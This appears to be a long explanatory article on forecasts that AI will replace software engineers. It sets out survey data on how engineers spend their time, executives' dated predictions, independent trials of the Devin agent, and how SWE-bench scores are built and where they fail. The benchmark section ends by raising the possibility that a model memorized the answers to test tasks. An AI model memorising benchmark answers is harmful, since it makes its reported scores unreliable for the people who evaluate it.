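# Claims that AI will replace programmers, and what tests on real software engineering work show

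## What does a software engineer do, and what would count as replacing one?

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Employers loosely use several titles for the people who do it, including software engineer, developer and programmer. Since 2024, AI companies, executives and commentators have predicted that AI will soon write nearly all code, or that it will do a software engineer's whole job. These predictions are about language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and code and then produce new text or code on request.

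Those two predictions differ more than they seem to, because writing code is only part of the job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a government guide to the occupation, lists developers' duties ranging from analysing what users need to documenting the system for future maintenance. It describes writing code as "not their primary responsibility", which probably reflects an older division of labour in which developers designed programs and separate programmers coded them. In surveys, developers still report coding as one of their largest activities, though it takes up less of the week than an outsider might guess.

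### One feature, from complaint to running software

In an invented example, a company sells appointment software to dental clinics, and a receptionist writes in to complain that his calendar is always full of gaps.

An engineer phones him and learns that the calendar works fine. Patients cancel at the last minute, and he fills the gaps by working down a paper list of people who wanted an earlier appointment. He wants the software to text those people. The engineer now needs to know whether the first offer should go to whoever has waited longest or to whoever is in pain, and how long a patient gets to answer before the offer moves on. The original complaint didn't include any of this information. Engineers call this stage requirements gathering.

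The engineer then designs the feature. She has to decide where to keep the waiting list, and she chooses the simplest arrangement, a separate list for each clinic. She also has to decide what happens when two patients accept the same slot within a second of each other. She writes up her conclusions as an *issue*, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. She files it with the project's *repository*, the folder that holds the code, its tests and the history of every change.

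She starts writing code only at this point. Her edits, which together make up a *patch*, change six files, none of which she wrote. She adds automated tests, small programs that run the software and check the result. One of them has two patients accept at once and checks that only one gets the booking. She then submits everything as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the repository. A *maintainer* reads it. He decides which changes the project accepts and is responsible for the code afterwards. He notices that she has written a second version of a date-handling routine the project already has, and asks her to use the existing one. After she does, he *merges* the pull request, adding its changes to the main code.

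Patients can't use the feature until the company deploys it, which means putting the new version on the computers that serve customers. The company starts with five clinics in case something breaks. A clinic in another time zone reports that its patients are getting offers at five in the morning, and the engineer has to find the fault and fix it. A year later, a chain of clinics asks for one waiting list across all its branches. Giving each clinic its own list was sensible at the time, but changing that now takes the company a month of work.

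Much of software engineering is work other than writing new code. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists generating code as one task among many. The others include refactoring (rewriting working code so that people can follow and extend it), moving code to another programming language, making it faster, testing it and reviewing other people's changes. Some of these jobs can take a long time, and one team needed a year to move its code between two versions of the language Scala. Armando Solar-Lezama, the paper's senior author, complained in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that popular accounts reduce the profession to "the undergrad programming part", where someone hands you a specification for a little function and you write it.

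AI tools entered this process at the coding stage. Early ones completed the line or function a developer was typing. A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps without a person directing each one. The engineer in the example could give an agent her issue and get back a complete pull request. Agents spread quickly after they appeared in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, estimates adoption at 22% to 29% within months.

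Researchers compare models and agents on *repository benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks from real repositories. In SWE-bench, for years the standard one, a model receives an issue and writes a patch, which is then graded by *hidden tests* (automated checks that the model does not see). This covers the middle of the work in the clinic story. Someone has already decided what the software should do, because the hidden tests define correct behaviour in advance, and grading ends before a maintainer reads the code.

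### How engineers divide their time

The most detailed recent figures come from Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*. They interviewed 12 developers to draw up a list of 16 activities, then invited 6,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in India and the United States to report how many hours they had spent on each in the past working week. In June and July 2024, 484 of them completed the survey. Coding new features took about 11% of their time, slightly less than communication and meetings at about 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing pull requests 5%, and the rest went to eleven smaller activities. The developers wanted to spend about 20% of the week coding and 15% designing.

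The survey has weaknesses. Only 8% of the invited developers completed it, and all of them worked at Microsoft, which was in the middle of a security drive that may have made the week atypical. But older and newer studies reached similar conclusions. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, gathered 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers some years earlier and concluded that developers "spend little time on development". Russo (2021), in *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home*, compared that study's breakdown of a typical day with the answers of 192 engineers during the first pandemic lockdowns. The highest share for coding comes from the smallest sample, the 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026).

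| Share of working time | Meyer and colleagues (before 2020) | Russo (April 2020) | Kumar and colleagues (2024) | *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 17% | 18% | 11% | 29% |
| Debugging | 14% | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Testing | 8% | 11% | not given | 10% |
| Meetings | 15% | 8% | 12% (with other communication) | 17% |
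| Code review | 5% | 5% | 5% | not given |

The spread probably owes more to how studies define coding than to faulty memory. When researchers at the University of Zurich monitored 20 developers instead of asking them, coding took up 21% of the day, or about an hour and a half. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which collects earlier estimates, gives a range of 11% to 16% for studies with fine-grained categories, and more than 60% for one that counts debugging, refactoring and similar work as coding. Agents also debug and write tests, so the part of the job they can at least attempt is a good deal larger than the time engineers spend writing new code. In the breakdown from Meyer and colleagues, coding, debugging, testing and review add up to 44% of the day. People who want to play down AI tend to quote the low figures for coding alone.

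Agents also change how engineers spend their week. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) questioned professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 people answered both times. They found that 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code. Some of the freed time appears to go into directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build such agents, 18 of whom also use them in their daily work. As their coding work shrank, their work on requirements, coordination and deployment stayed much the same and became more visible. These are early adopters' impressions, though, and neither study reports the hours spent on each activity.

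### Four meanings of "replace"

In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he complained that people had taken this to mean that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary, and called the two ideas "worlds apart". It helps to separate four claims: that AI will write most of the code, that it will finish whole tasks unaided, that each engineer will produce more with its help, and that companies will employ fewer engineers.

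Researchers can estimate how much code AI writes by asking developers or by looking for traces that the tools leave in repositories. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, run between May and July 2026 by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. On average, they attributed about 47% of their code entirely to agents, 38% to themselves with AI assistance and 27% to themselves alone. (The shares exceed 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only about 22% said agents wrote more than 80% of their code. But even an exact count of lines would prove little about the job. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, compilers, which translate code into instructions a machine can run, already write "all the lines of software" in one sense. Amodei agreed, and called his own 90% figure a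 very weak criterion.

Researchers can test whether AI can finish whole tasks by giving an agent a task, withholding help and checking the result. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a whole task. Gu and colleagues grade tasks by scope, from a single function up to an entire repository, and by how much a human intervenes. At their highest level of autonomy, the AI itself identifies what needs changing and turns to a person only when necessary or for a final check. An agent that writes the function to pick the next patient on the waiting list has finished a task, and so has one that starts from the receptionist's complaint and ends with text messages going out at a reasonable hour, but the second result would be much stronger evidence that AI could replace an engineer. AI can also do all of an engineer's job sooner if the job is defined more narrowly. Amodei's idea of end-to-end work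 included setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos. When Patel suggested that an engineer's job might also involve setting out a grand vision, Amodei answered that this was the company's job.

Claims about output per engineer need a comparison with the same kind of work done without AI. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, has developers describe tasks they intend to do, then randomly assigns each task to an "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" condition. Without random assignment, developers could use AI only on the tasks that suit it, which would make the tool look better than it is. This method is getting harder to use because a growing share of developers would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour, so those who still take part may not be typical. Asking people how much time they save is easier but less complete. The survey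 in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked respondents how many hours their own tool had saved or lost them, which leaves out the time they spend dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material. A large share of AI-written lines doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20% in the same interview in which he reported that AI was writing 90% of the lines at Anthropic.

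Testing a claim about headcount requires employment data and an estimate of how many engineers companies would have hired without AI. It also matters whom the statistics count, because people can cite the Bureau of Labor Statistics to argue either that programmers are disappearing or that software engineers are thriving. The bureau put the number of US software developers at about 1.7 million in 2025 and projects 10% growth by 2035. Its *Computer Programmers* covers a much smaller occupation, which had 121,200 jobs in 2024 and is projected to shrink by 6% by 2034. According to *Computer Programmers* in O*NET, an official catalogue of occupations, these programmers work from specifications that developers or other people draw up.

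A company can have AI type most of its code and still employ more engineers than before. Suppose the dental software company has ten engineers, agents now type 90% of the code, and the team finishes 55 customer requests a quarter, up from 40. The clinics have 300 more requests waiting, so the owner keeps all ten engineers and hires an eleventh to spend her days on the phone with receptionists.

Suppose instead that the clinics want only 40 improvements a quarter. Eight engineers could deliver them, and the owner might well let two go, even though the tools and the share of AI-written code are the same. Amodei described this choice, saying that companies can do the same thing with fewer resources or do more with the resources they have (Fortune, 2026). Headcount can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. If the company lost its largest customer, it might dismiss three engineers who had written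 all their code without AI.

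## What have AI companies and commentators claimed, and which predictions came true?

Many of the best-known forecasts about AI and programmers come from people who sell AI, and headline writers tend to drop the speaker's hedges. Transcripts and original posts are available for most of these forecasts, so readers can check what each person predicted, by when, and which of the four meanings of "replace" they were using.

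### Devin, "the first AI software engineer"

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" and wrote that it could handle engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Cognition had also tried Devin on paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and reported that it could do them. The post mentioned $21 million from investors and invited readers to "Hire Devin".

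The announcement's one concrete figure, a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, is accurate. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the company ran Devin on 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, with 45 minutes for each and no human help. Devin's patches passed the hidden tests on 79 of them, and Cognition published the patches so that others could check. The best earlier model had scored 1.96%, or 4.80% when researchers told it which files to edit. This was a big advance, but Devin still failed on 86% of the issues. Cognition acknowledged that the models underlying Devin and its rivals had probably seen these popular repositories in training. Cognition also tried showing Devin the tests in advance, which is how some engineers work but requires someone to write the tests first. With the tests, Devin's success rate on a sample of 100 issues rose to 23%.

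Independent trials followed after Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI gave it ten tasks on the company's chat application, which cost $212. Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest task and partly succeeded at one other. For *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a team at Answer.AI that included Johno Whitaker, Isaac Flath and Hamel Husain tested it on 20 tasks over a month. Devin failed at 14 and succeeded at three, and the other three results were inconclusive.

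Devin did well at moving data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet. The team then asked it to deploy several applications together in a way that the hosting service Railway doesn't support. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that don't exist. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a new feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

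Both trials were small, and the testers chose the tasks and graded the results. At least three of Answer.AI's failures involved nbdev, a tool central to that company's work, which Devin could not learn to use from the documentation. Even so, Devin cleanly completed only four of 30 tasks, far short of what a company would need from an engineer it hired. The Answer.AI team found no way to predict which tasks would succeed.

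Cognition has improved Devin since then. In a 2025 performance review, which its partner WWT republished, the company reported that the merge rate for Devin's pull requests had doubled in a year. It also said that coding takes up only 20% of engineering time, a figure it used to promote Devin's help with planning and documentation.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei how AI would affect jobs. Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that after a year "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

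In his next sentence, which got less attention, he said programmers would still have to specify what the app was for, make the overall design decisions, fit the code to other people's code and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to take over these tasks eventually, calling them "all those little islands". Earlier in the conversation, he had said with 70% or 80% confidence that AI able to do any remote worker's job was two to four years away. His famous forecast was therefore about writing code, and he gave a much later date for the rest of the job.

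Entrepreneur reported that AI would write "every line of code within the next year", but Amodei had said only that it "may". A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) also dropped the "may", although Fore noted that the executives disagreed about timing.

In September 2025, when the six months ended, Amodei said Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei answered that this was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

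Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from autumn 2025, is the most careful check of the claim. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, concluded that a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company-wide average was more like 50% of merged lines. It relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't verify the estimate. It also noted that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his forecast had come true and that AI was moving fast. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and Amodei told Patel that the company's revenue grew from about $1 billion in 2024 to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025.

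By January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic. That would make it about four months late, a reasonable error for a forecast of this kind. The forecast was much less accurate for programmers in general. In the JetBrains survey of mid-2026, eight to ten months after the deadline, agents' share of code was about 47%. Even counting every AI-assisted line as AI's work and scaling the shares to total 100% gives only about 76%.

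### Why counts of AI-written code differ

Companies publish these percentages without a common definition, which can nearly double the result. Redwood Research's figure of about 50% for Anthropic counts lines merged into shared code. Redwood thought the share would be closer to 90% if it counted all useful code, including scripts that are run once and thrown away. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines a week, half of them written by AI, and also have AI write 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has then written 50% of the merged code, but 4,500 of the 5,000 total lines, or 90%.

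"Written by AI" can also mean different things. It can describe the end of a half-typed line that a developer accepted as a suggestion, or edits to six files that AI made from a description of a feature. A company can count one or both, and executives seldom specify which in their public talks.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known figure of this sort in April 2025 at LlamaCon, a Meta conference for developers. GeekWire reported his estimate that software had written "maybe 20, 30%" of the code "inside of our repos today". He probably meant new code, since Microsoft also stores decades of code written before language models existed. He also said that AI was doing better in Python than in C++, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2025). Two companies with equally good tools could therefore report different shares if they use different languages.

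Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code unit, told NPR for *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) that Claude Code wrote most of the code, but he declined to give a percentage. He said his team was "still working on the science" of a precise number.

Even a precise figure for AI's share of code would be hard to convert into a gain in output. When code takes less effort to produce, people produce more of it, including code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and this extra code raises AI's share. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. One reader would have expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that engineers are responsible for the code they merge, so it should still be worth having. Redwood still considered the share of merged lines worth tracking because it is easier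 to measure than a speed-up.

### Mark Zuckerberg's three forecasts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made three forecasts in 2025 that reporters often blend into one. He made the first in January on Joe Rogan's podcast. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code. In a longer excerpt printed by Sportskeeda, he said the AI would be very expensive to run at first, and that much of the code in Meta's apps would be "built by AI engineers instead of people engineers" only "over time". Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* (2025) described the forecast as an AI, likely to arrive that year, that could "replace mid-level engineers at the company".

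Zuckerberg made the other two predictions in April, and both were about work on Llama, Meta's family of language models. At LlamaCon he said that within a year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI", as Communications of the ACM reported. In an interview the same month, he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's coding and research agents, which were meant to advance Llama. "And I don't mean autocomplete", he added, describing a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than a very good member of the team. The interview's title, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* (Patel, 2025), extends his guess about Llama research to the whole company.

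Zuckerberg's commercial interest differed from Amodei's. He told Patel that Meta was building its coding agents mainly for its own use. But Meta was also spending heavily on AI and had reason to show that the money would pay off. Zuckerberg was also more cautious about output than the headlines about him. He said Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas than it had computing power or users to test them with, so an AI that produced more ideas would not help much until its ideas were better than the team's best.

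Zuckerberg's January forecast failed if "mid-level engineer" means someone who does the job. As late as October 2025, Cherny told NPR that "in the end, it's a human that's doing the work" and that an engineer should review every line. If Zuckerberg only meant that AI would write code about as well as a mid-level engineer on some tasks, the forecast is too vague to score. The deadlines for the April forecasts passed in April and October 2026. Checking them requires a count from Meta, and Zuckerberg said at LlamaCon that he had no figure comparable to Nadella's.

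Some forecasts are so hedged that no result could refute them. Windows Central quoted Matt Garman, head of Amazon Web Services, as saying that in 24 months, "or some amount of time", it was "possible that most developers are not coding".

### "Six to 12 months" and "no one developing software"

In January 2026 Amodei moved from code to the whole job. The occasion was a panel at Davos with Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Amodei described engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote code themselves. They let the model write it, then edited it and did "the things around it". He went on: "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all of what SWEs do end to end". (SWE stands for software engineer.)

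The window therefore runs from July 2026 to January 2027. Readers who see the remark undated in a later post will think the deadline is later than it is. Amodei changed his estimate a few weeks later, telling Patel he expected AI to manage end-to-end coding in "one or two years". In the same interview, he said demand for software engineers would eventually fall by 90%, but gave no date. He also said engineers could find higher-level work even after AI did all of their present tasks.

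Hassabis was more cautious. He agreed that coding is easier to automate than most work, because a computer can check the result. But he thought AI could not yet come up with the right question, and he kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade.

The boldest dated statement about headcount comes from Christian Klein, chief executive of SAP, which mainly sells business software. In June 2026 he told the Australian Financial Review that "there is a chance that in three to four years" nobody would be developing software inside the company. A trade publication reported this under the headline *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

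Klein wanted more data scientists, and product managers who understand businesses and can "vibe code" (produce software by describing it to an AI in plain language). He did not predict that SAP would shrink. Those product managers would still be developing software, so SAP could fulfil part of the forecast by changing job titles. Klein was also speaking to investors. SAP's shares had fallen 34% that year amid fears that AI would let customers build their own business software, and he argued in the same interview that SAP's data would protect the company.

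The table sets the dated claims against the four meanings of "replace", as things stood in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | AI writes most code | AI finishes whole tasks | Each engineer produces more | Fewer engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, March 2024 | None (claim about the present) | No claim | Failed: 4 full successes in 30 trial tasks | Promised, no figure | No claim |
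| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | End of 2025 | Much of it, no date | Missed, if it meant the job | No claim | Implied, no date |
| Amodei, March 2025 | September 2025 for 90% of code | Missed; about four months late at Anthropic | Open: 2027 to 2029 | Expected, no figure | No dated claim |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | April and October 2026 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Warned of bottlenecks | No claim |
| Amodei, January 2026 | July 2026 to January 2027 | Already so for some Anthropic engineers | Open | No figure | No dated claim |
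| Klein, June 2026 | 2029 to 2030 | Implied | Implied | No claim | Open, for developers only |

None of these executives put a number on output per engineer, although that is the claim a customer would most want to check.

### Forecasters who expected too little

People without a product to sell have mostly erred in the other direction. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published forecasts for 2026. One was about the *time horizon*, METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete. A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled human five hours. The best model in January had a time horizon of roughly five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

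Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the previous leader. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours.

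She conceded early, since 12 hours is still less than 24, and the measurement was uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model and had only estimated how long many of those tasks would take people. She also doubted that a model with a horizon of several weeks could run a project of any size, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers can finish without knowing the whole might itself take two months.

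In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world affairs, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters also expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, at the stricter standard of succeeding 80% of the time, and it did so in April.

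The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

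Company leaders turned out to be slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Amodei's 90% forecast fits this rule at Anthropic, where it came true after about ten months, but not in the profession as a whole, where agents were writing about half the code after 14 to 16 months. Applied to Amodei's Davos remark, the rule would put AI that does most of an engineer's job between mid-2026 and early 2029, a range too wide to be useful for career planning.

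Progress was also somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI advances exceptionally fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the optimists a worse record. By August it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including Amodei's 90% and a forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases are too few for a general verdict, and the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the least careful. Its result differs from Todd's partly because they scored different things. Todd mostly looked at benchmark scores and revenue, where AI beat expectations,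 while two of the ledger's misses are about how widely people use AI at work, which depends on employers as well as on the models. By Todd's account, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now.

### Engineers who reject "coding is solved"

The claims grew blunter during 2026. According to a Fortune headline in February, Claude Code's creator said that software engineers "could go extinct this year". *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'* (Hale, 2026) reported a similar claim in September.

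Many engineers who disagree use AI heavily. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) describes himself as an early adopter who builds products on language models. He accepts that AI has made creating code much cheaper, but says that maintenance, reliability and security account for most of the cost of software that runs at scale. He thinks people can skip reading AI-written code in personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation, where mistakes do little harm, and in cyberattacks, where harm is the aim. He argues that medical, financial and aviation software needs a person who is accountable for it, and that "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand."

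Simon Willison, an independent developer and AI researcher, told NPR in October 2025 that AI could plausibly write a high percentage of code, and reported that experienced programmers could be two to five times as productive on certain tasks. He still expected the work to need at least as many people, because "Our job is to deliver systems that solve problems." Others NPR interviewed were less impressed. Colton Voege, a software engineer, liked AI for small, single-use tools, but had watched agents go into "death spirals" of testing and retesting. An engineer at Amazon was redoing a colleague's project by hand after AI produced code that nobody understood. These accounts describe the tools of 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are much better.

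Ewerlöf also argues that coding will be one of the last things that language models master, because a computer rejects code that is even slightly wrong. Hassabis draws the opposite conclusion, because a model can use those automatic rejections to keep trying until it gets the code right. Progress since 2024 supports Hassabis on this point. It is weaker evidence about maintenance and security, where a mistake may take months to show up and no automatic check catches it at the time.

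The argument from accountability is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how many engineers a company needs. A hospital software company might keep one engineer to be accountable for code that ten people used to write. By Ewerlöf's reasoning, that engineer could answer for only as much code as they can understand.

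## What do scores on repository benchmarks show?

Repository benchmarks provide much of the evidence for the claim that AI can finish whole software tasks unaided. Before March 2024, the best model working without help solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, according to R&D World (2026). These scores reflect real progress, and the best coding agents can now fix most well-described problems in well-tested open-source projects.

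The percentages themselves are less reliable. OpenAI found faults in about a sixth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and nearly a third of the tasks in its successor, SWE-bench Pro. These faults can make correct code fail or let incomplete code pass, so a single score can contain errors in both directions.

### How a merged fix becomes a test

The tasks in SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, are based on work that people had already finished. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Someone had pointed out that its login code queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The project fixed this with two lines that stop the login early if the username or password is missing.

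Turning a fix like this into a task takes several steps, as Chen, Liu and colleagues explain in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026):

1. The creators search popular open-source projects for merged pull requests that resolve a reported issue and also change the project's tests.
2. They restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
3. They run the new tests on the old code and again on the fixed code. They keep the task only if tests that failed the first time pass the second time.
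4. They give the model the issue and the old repository. They withhold the *reference solution*, which is the fix that the project merged.
5. They apply the model's patch and run the hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. For the Django task, such a test could attempt a login without a username and count the database queries. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after the real fix and catch damage to the rest of the software. A patch that made Django refuse every login would pass the test for the issue, because it would never query the database, but it would fail the regression tests, because ordinary users could no longer log in. A model gets credit for a task only if its patch passes every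 test in both sets.

This method takes little effort, and nobody has to read the model's code. In principle, it also lets a model solve the problem in its own way, but the project's developers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, already knowing what it looked like.

The original benchmark was also narrow. Its 2,294 tasks came from 12 Python repositories, and 850 of the tasks came from Django, a web toolkit (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). More than a third of a model's score therefore depended on its skill with Django.

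### Rising scores and replacement benchmarks

Cognition's Devin scored 13.86% on a quarter of these tasks in March 2024. Some of the failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. Some issues were too vague to act on, some tests accepted only one specific solution, and some tests failed because of the computer's set-up rather than the patch. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting Verified scores whenever they launched a model. The best score was 80.9% by February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

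In 2025 OpenAI's researchers released a different kind of test, SWE-Lancer, which includes managerial decisions as well as engineering tasks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it, and none solved a majority of the tasks. According to ITPro's *Frontier models are still unable to solve the majority of tasks*, the models located faults faster than people could but often misunderstood how a fault spread across several files. On one user interface problem, o1 fixed the basic fault but missed several related ones, while Claude found the cause but wrote an incomplete fix that failed the tests. SWE-Lancer's published results describe models from 2024, though people still cite it as evidence that AI can't do the job.

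SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI maintains, was meant to be harder than Verified and closer to real work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, and Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model, scored 80.0%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a company-reported score of 89.9%, according to *Terminal-Bench 2*, a page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

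A score also depends on the software that lets the model open files and run commands, and on how the tester runs the benchmark. The 58.6% for GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's own figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the same model scored only 31 on Pro when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Scale AI runs all models through the same set-up, and the highest score on its leaderboard in mid-September was 61.5%. That leaderboard covers a different selection of models, so the set-up doesn't explain all of the gap between 61.5% and 89.9%. Still, comparing one company's figure with another's can easily mislead.

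### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026, scores on Verified were improving slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

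The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. One example involves Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of how a program is organised. A user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name, even though the user's request didn't mention it. A model's code could draw the diagrams correctly and still fail because its function had a different name.

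In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One example comes from SymPy, a program for doing algebra. A user reported that its function for finding roots in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts, sometimes missed the answer zero. For instance, 0 is a fifth root of 289 modulo 17, because 289 is 17 × 17 and leaves no remainder, but the function didn't return it. The developer's pull request fixed this fault and two others. The tests cover all three, but the model receives only the report about zero. OpenAI's models often fixed the reported fault but not the other two. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had miscellaneous problems.

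OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in Verified and found 59.4% of them, or about 82, to be flawed. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The true number of flawed tasks may be higher, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. It would have missed tasks with tests so weak that almost any patch passes.

Models pass some of the flawed tasks, so the best score in February, 80.9%, doesn't mean that AI had solved nearly all of the 84% that were sound. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If a model solved about 404 tasks, for a score of 80.9%, and 31 of them were flawed, it would have solved 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. Its published score would then understate its success on sound tasks by eight points.

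Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% is well above the supposed ceiling. The model failed only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. There are several possible explanations. Some of its patches may have happened to match what the strict tests required, since `get_annotation` is a fairly natural name for a function that gets annotations. The reviewers may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. The model may also have memorized the answers.

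### Remembered and copied answers

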